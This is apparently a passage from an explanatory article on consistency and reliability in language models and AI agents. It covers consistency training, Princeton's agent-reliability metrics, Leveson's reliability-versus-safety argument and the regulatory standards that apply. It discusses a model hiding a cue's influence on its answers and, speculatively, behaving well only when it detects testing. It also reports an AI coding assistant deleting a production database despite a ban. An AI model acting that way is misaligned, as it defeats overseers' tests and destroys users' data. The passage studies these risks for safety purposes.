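A run that follows the cue gets a reward of −0.21, and one that doesn't gets +0.14. The reward doesn't depend on anything else in the answer, including whether it mentions the cue.

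On the type of cue used in training, rate matching reduced cue-following less than output matching did. On five other types, it reduced cue-following as much as output matching for Llama and more for GPT-OSS-20B. It didn't significantly reduce mentions of any of those five, although mentions of the training cue did fall for GPT-OSS-20B. Rate matching needed 64 training questions, compared with at least 2,000 for output matching, but each question required 256 sampled answers.

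The researchers ran each prompt only once in these tests, so some of the switches must have been ordinary variation between runs. As training removes the switches that the cue caused, a larger share of the remaining switches are due to chance, and the model is less likely to mention the cue in those cases. Mentions could therefore fall even if the model isn't hiding the cue's influence. But rate matching reduced Llama's switches on the five other cue types by about as much without a significant fall in mentions, so chance probably isn't the whole explanation.

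### Would a consistent model be easier to oversee?

In an appendix, Pres and colleagues discuss two safety objections to their proposal, one of which is that people may judge consistency badly. If φ depends on human ratings of a model's explanations, training may reward explanations that sound convincing, whether or not they are true.

The other objection is more speculative. A model trained to behave consistently in many situations and to describe its own behaviour correctly may learn to represent what it is and how people treat it, if that is an efficient way to do both. It could use this self-model to recognise when someone is testing it. If it had also learned bad goals, it could pursue them more strategically and behave well when observed.

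Pres and colleagues don't consider these objections decisive. They reply that a model trained to describe itself accurately might report that it intends to deceive, and that deception is harder to keep up when a model's answers must be consistent across many situations. They still want separate tests for deception and for awareness of being tested.

If consistency training checks a model's account of its reasons against its actual behaviour, the model scores lower when it hides a cue's influence on its answer. Training that matches outputs makes no such check, and in the experiment by Imran and colleagues it made the models' accounts of their reasoning less complete.

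## Consistency as a reliability property and as a safety property

In fields such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers usually ask separately whether a system keeps doing its job and how much harm it could cause. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, apply this approach to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. The researchers, who work at Princeton University, measure four things:

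| Dimension | What they measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same result, use the same actions and cost the same |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds after tool faults, changes in data format or reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

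They use "safety" narrowly to mean the harm an agent can do during ordinary tasks. They don't test attacks or ask whether the agent has good goals.

### Repeated runs and reworded instructions

The Princeton group uses "consistency" only for repeated runs of the same task. If an agent solves a task in a share p of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

On a task run five times, an agent scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36 if it succeeds four times and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. An agent that always fails scores (0 − 1)² = 1, the same as one that always succeeds. An agent's overall score is its average over all tasks.

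The formula comes from the variance of the results. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². Two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the score is also 1 minus twice the rate of disagreement.

An agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score, because the score measures consistency separately from correctness. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of runs. One always solves the same 60% of tasks and scores 1, and its developer can learn which tasks not to give it. The other scores 0.04 because it has a 60% chance of success on every task, so users can't depend on it for any group of tasks.

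A small number of runs makes agents look more consistent than they are. With n runs, the expected score is too high by 4p(1 − p)/n, where p is the agent's probability of success. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but on average it scores 0.2 with five runs and 0.33 with three.

Rabanser and colleagues put reworded instructions under robustness and use a different formula for them:

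prompt robustness = accuracy on paraphrases / accuracy on the original wording

They count any value above 1 as 1. Like any comparison of averages, the measure misses flips that cancel out. A model that is 80% accurate in each of two wordings scores 1, even if its answers to four of ten questions flip, two from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. Applying the outcome formula across the two wordings would give 0.6, because six questions would score 1 and four would score 0.

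GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task, with typing mistakes and abbreviations like those of real users. Rabanser and colleagues do not report checking that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. In one of their examples, a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands becomes a question about the population of Paris. The answer is the same, but the agent has one less step to do.

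### The path to the result

An agent can succeed in two runs through different sequences of actions. Trajectory consistency compares these sequences using two measures. For example, a coding agent might read a file, edit it and run the tests in one run, and in another read the file, run the tests and then edit it.

The first measure compares how often each type of action occurs. Both runs have one read, one edit and one test, so they score 1. The second measure counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. Here two of the three actions have to change, so the score is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

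The agents in the study generally scored higher on the first measure than on the second, because they tended to choose similar actions in each run but in a different order. The changing order can make an agent's work harder to review or undo, even when the result is right. But an agent that can take several routes may cope better with an obstacle, so Rabanser and colleagues let users leave trajectory consistency out of the average.

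The last part of consistency is cost. In the paper's example, an agent that uses 1,000 tokens for one run of a request and 50,000 for the next is very hard to budget for.

### Fifteen models on two sets of tasks

The Princeton group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used the remaining 26. The agents ran each task five times, at temperature 0 if the model had that setting.

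Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over these two years. Overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs differ more. The consistency formula may also contribute, because a weak model that fails almost every time gets a high consistency score. The researchers give this explanation for why some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions.

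Some of the variation may have come from outside the models. GAIA agents search the live web, which can change between runs. In τ-bench, a simulated customer talks to the agent and may word its replies differently each time.

Models coped well with tool faults and format changes but differed widely on reworded instructions, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, but their fault test was mild. Their software started a fault in 20% of tool calls, then made up to three attempts to recover, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. According to the published pseudocode, only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would have ended in a fault for the agent to handle.

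The group's website gives scores for individual models. The table combines Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. OpenAI released the two models about four months apart.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 60.3 | 79.5 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Predictability | 0.695 | 0.844 |
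| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Safety | 0.968 | 0.962 |

Accuracy rose by 19 points, while outcome consistency barely changed. The accuracy figures fit three runs per task, not the five in the paper, with 47 successes out of 78 for GPT-5.2 and 62 for GPT-5.5. If each task did have three runs, the consistency scores imply the following numbers of tasks:

| Result over three runs | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
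|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |
| Always failed | 7 or 8 | 2 or 3 |
| Mixed | 6 | 5 |

GPT-5.5 added about six tasks to those the agent solves every time, a large improvement for users. Most of this gain doesn't affect outcome consistency, because a task the agent always fails scores the same as one it always solves. The number of tasks users can depend on can therefore grow quickly even when outcome consistency improves slowly.

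### Why safety stays out of the average

The safety score is

1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity of the violations)

A language model checks each run for violations, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check. Each run with a violation gets a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of runs, and the average severity of those runs was 0.6, so its score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.962.

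Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of overall reliability because an average can hide rare disasters. Suppose an agent behaves safely in 99% of runs and causes severe harm in the rest, giving it a safety score of 0.99. If safety made up a quarter of the average, the harmful runs would lower overall reliability by only 0.0025, and a gain of 0.01 in consistency would cancel out that drop. They therefore treat safety as a separate requirement that good scores elsewhere can't offset.

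The safety score has a similar weakness. Minor violations in 4% of runs also give a score of 0.99, so anyone deciding whether to use an agent needs to know the number of severe violations as well.

The two OpenAI models show why reliability and safety should be scored separately. GPT-5.5 was more reliable overall than GPT-5.2 but had a slightly lower safety score. The safety difference is too small to mean much, since it probably reflects five runs with a violation instead of four.

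### The case for a reliability property only

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 27-version experiment with John Knight, has worked on the safety of software-controlled systems for about 40 years. In a column for Communications of the ACM, she argues that reliability and safety are different properties and can conflict. A gun that fires whenever someone pulls the trigger is equally reliable in an empty desert and in a crowded mall, but safe only in the desert. A chemical plant can reliably produce its chemicals while polluting the area around it.

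Unchanged software can also become dangerous when it is reused in a different system. Navigation software worked safely in the Ariane 4 rocket, but its reuse in Ariane 5 led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite. Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people and surroundings, and that nobody can establish it by examining the software alone.

The same argument applies to a code generator. If the code it writes always inserts a user's name directly into a database command, every program it writes for that task will have the same security flaw. Rewording the request won't reveal the flaw, because the generator makes the same mistake every time. Another generator might write programs that often fail to compile, which makes it unreliable but may harm nobody if the developer tries again.

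Leveson (2012) writes in *Engineering a Safer World*, "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, by a reliability engineer, quotes this sentence and agrees that a system can have either property without the other. But from more than 30 years of experience, the engineer believes that reliable operations tend to be safer. The version in ReliaMag attributes this to fewer unexpected stops and starts, which require operators to regain control quickly.

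That is a good reason to value consistency in a plant where sudden changes are dangerous. The reason is less relevant to a code generator that makes the same security mistake every day, because nothing unexpected happens until an attacker finds the flaw.

Another reply is that the definition of reliability should include safety. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count privacy breaches, unauthorised actions and unsafe tool use as reliability failures. On this definition, an agent that completes every task but leaks customer data is unreliable. The dispute is therefore partly about words. However, a broader definition covers only the harms someone has thought to list. Leveson's objection still applies to the others, since a system can meet every written requirement and still cause an accident because a requirement was wrong or missing.

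She reports that virtually all the software-related accidents she has studied began with unsafe requirements, and that none came from code that failed to implement correct, complete and safe requirements. If this also holds for generated code, making a generator more consistent will prevent few accidents. But coding errors may cause a larger share of the harm from generated code. Developers of safety-critical software check their code unusually thoroughly, while language models make many simple coding mistakes and some users run the code without reading it.

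### The case for a precondition of safety

A safety test covers a tiny fraction of the requests a model will receive, and its result applies to the rest only if the model behaves the same way on them. If a harmless detail about the customer can make generated code less secure, a test without that detail is weak evidence about requests that include it.

Suppose a coding agent must never delete a production database. It breaks this rule half the time under one wording in 50 and never under the others, so it breaks the rule in 1% of requests overall. A tester who runs one randomly chosen wording 300 times has a 98% chance of picking a harmless one and seeing no violations. A tester who runs 300 different wordings once each has a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The first tester wrongly assumes that the agent treats all the wordings alike.

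Real agents have broken rules of this kind. In 2025, Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. Rabanser and colleagues say that prompt robustness testing would show whether such a ban still holds after rewording. But their score measures how often the agent completes its task, and an agent could complete every task and still delete something it was told not to. To test the ban, they would have to count violations separately for each wording.

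In a response to a request for information on AI agent security, researchers at Princeton University list inconsistency across runs and failures after minor input changes among the problems that agents have even when nobody is attacking them.

One reply is that "precondition" is too strong. The second tester can fairly estimate the violation rate without assuming consistency, provided the 300 wordings are typical of actual use. A developer can also protect the database under every wording by withholding permission to delete it. Leveson's approach favours this kind of solution, because she recommends identifying dangers to the whole system and then designing it to remove or limit them.

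Both alternatives have limits. A sample of typical requests doesn't protect against an attacker who searches for the one bad wording in 50, and it becomes outdated when users start asking for different things. Permissions work for actions that the developer can block, but they can't stop a program from containing a subtle security flaw. In these cases, a safety claim does depend on some kind of consistency.

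But that consistency can be narrow. The agent may choose different actions and write different code each time, as long as it never deletes the database. High scores for identical text, identical steps or task success therefore do not show that the agent has this consistency.

Consistency also makes tests more informative about bad behaviour. If an agent deletes the database however the request is worded, a single test will reveal the fault. The agent is still unsafe, though, and training a model to answer equivalent inputs the same way can strengthen some of its existing faults.

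### The case for letting outputs vary

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that consistency isn't always desirable. They contrast a brainstorming tool, where variety is useful, with an agent that writes code in an automated release process, where users expect the same input to give the same output. They recommend that users weight or ignore each dimension according to the application.

Variation is useful even for tasks with a single right answer. During training, a model that always takes the same approach may never find a better one. When the model is in use, generating several different programs makes it more likely that at least one is correct, and comparing them can reveal errors.

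These benefits depend on a later step that compares the outputs or chooses among them, so a user who receives only one program gets the risk of variation without the benefits. Rabanser and colleagues make a related distinction between tools that assist a person and systems that act alone. In their example, an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable without supervision. The distinction is convincing where the person can recognise a bad result, but a reviewer who can't spot a security flaw offers little protection against it.

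If the request or a rule settles part of the output, that part should stay the same when someone repeats or rewords the request, while the rest can vary. Two good stories can differ in every sentence, and two correct programs can use different algorithms. But if the user asked for a story suitable for young children, both stories should be suitable. A decision on a refund request shouldn't vary either, because two different decisions on the same request can't both follow the airline's policy.

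The objection therefore holds against using consistency as a universal score, but it has little force against testing the features that a request specifies, even in creative writing.

### How rules and standards classify it

The main rules and standards discussed here mostly treat consistency as part of reliability or steady performance. None of them explicitly requires a model to give equivalent answers to reworded requests.

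**The EU AI Act.** *Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Because of the words "in those respects", a model that is 80% accurate under each of two wordings arguably performs consistently in accuracy, even if many individual answers change from one wording to the other. The article also requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies", which gives a regulator more reason to object to those changes, although it doesn't define "inconsistencies".

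These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. For high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm CMS.

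Writing code is not in itself a high-risk use, so Article 15 would not normally apply to an ordinary coding assistant. If a code generator were part of a high-risk system, the provider would have to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and keep its performance steady after updates. Article 15 lists backup systems as one way to achieve robustness, but several generated versions of a program would be a weak backup if they shared the same mistake.

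The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework lists "valid and reliable" and "safe" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI, and defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. In a comment to NIST, researchers at Princeton University describe the framework's reliability properties as foundational and argue that current tests measure accuracy almost exclusively.

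A developer following the framework would describe how people are expected to use the code generator, measure its failures under those conditions and decide how to respond to them. If users are likely to word the same task in many ways, the measurements should include several wordings. The framework doesn't set a maximum failure rate. Pan, Hong and Xie add that after changing the model, prompt or tools, the developer should retest whatever the change affects, because the old results may no longer apply.

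**The ISO/IEC definition.** ISO/IEC 27000, an international vocabulary for information security, defines reliability as consistent intended behaviour and results. Unlike the Princeton outcome score, this definition requires the behaviour to be intended as well as consistent. A code generator that writes the same wrong program every time gets a perfect outcome score but isn't reliable in the ISO/IEC sense. To apply the definition, a developer would have to specify what the programs should do and check that they do it consistently. The definition creates no duty by itself, but contracts and other standards can refer to it.

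**Flight software.** Rabanser and colleagues describe DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, as requiring deterministic behaviour and extensive testing. This requirement applies to the program that runs on the aircraft, which must respond predictably to the same inputs, whoever or whatever wrote it. Aviation handles safety separately, by assessing how serious each failure would be. The target for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours.

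A nondeterministic language model could therefore write flight software, as long as engineers verified each program as thoroughly as one written by a person. If they want to rely on the tool and skip some of this verification, they must qualify the tool, which means showing that its output is dependable enough to replace the skipped checks. DO-178B, the previous edition of the standard, allowed engineers to qualify only deterministic tools, meaning those that give the same output for the same input in the same environment.

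Batch-invariant serving would help a code generator meet that condition at temperature 0, but engineers would still have to test whether rewording a requirement changes the code.
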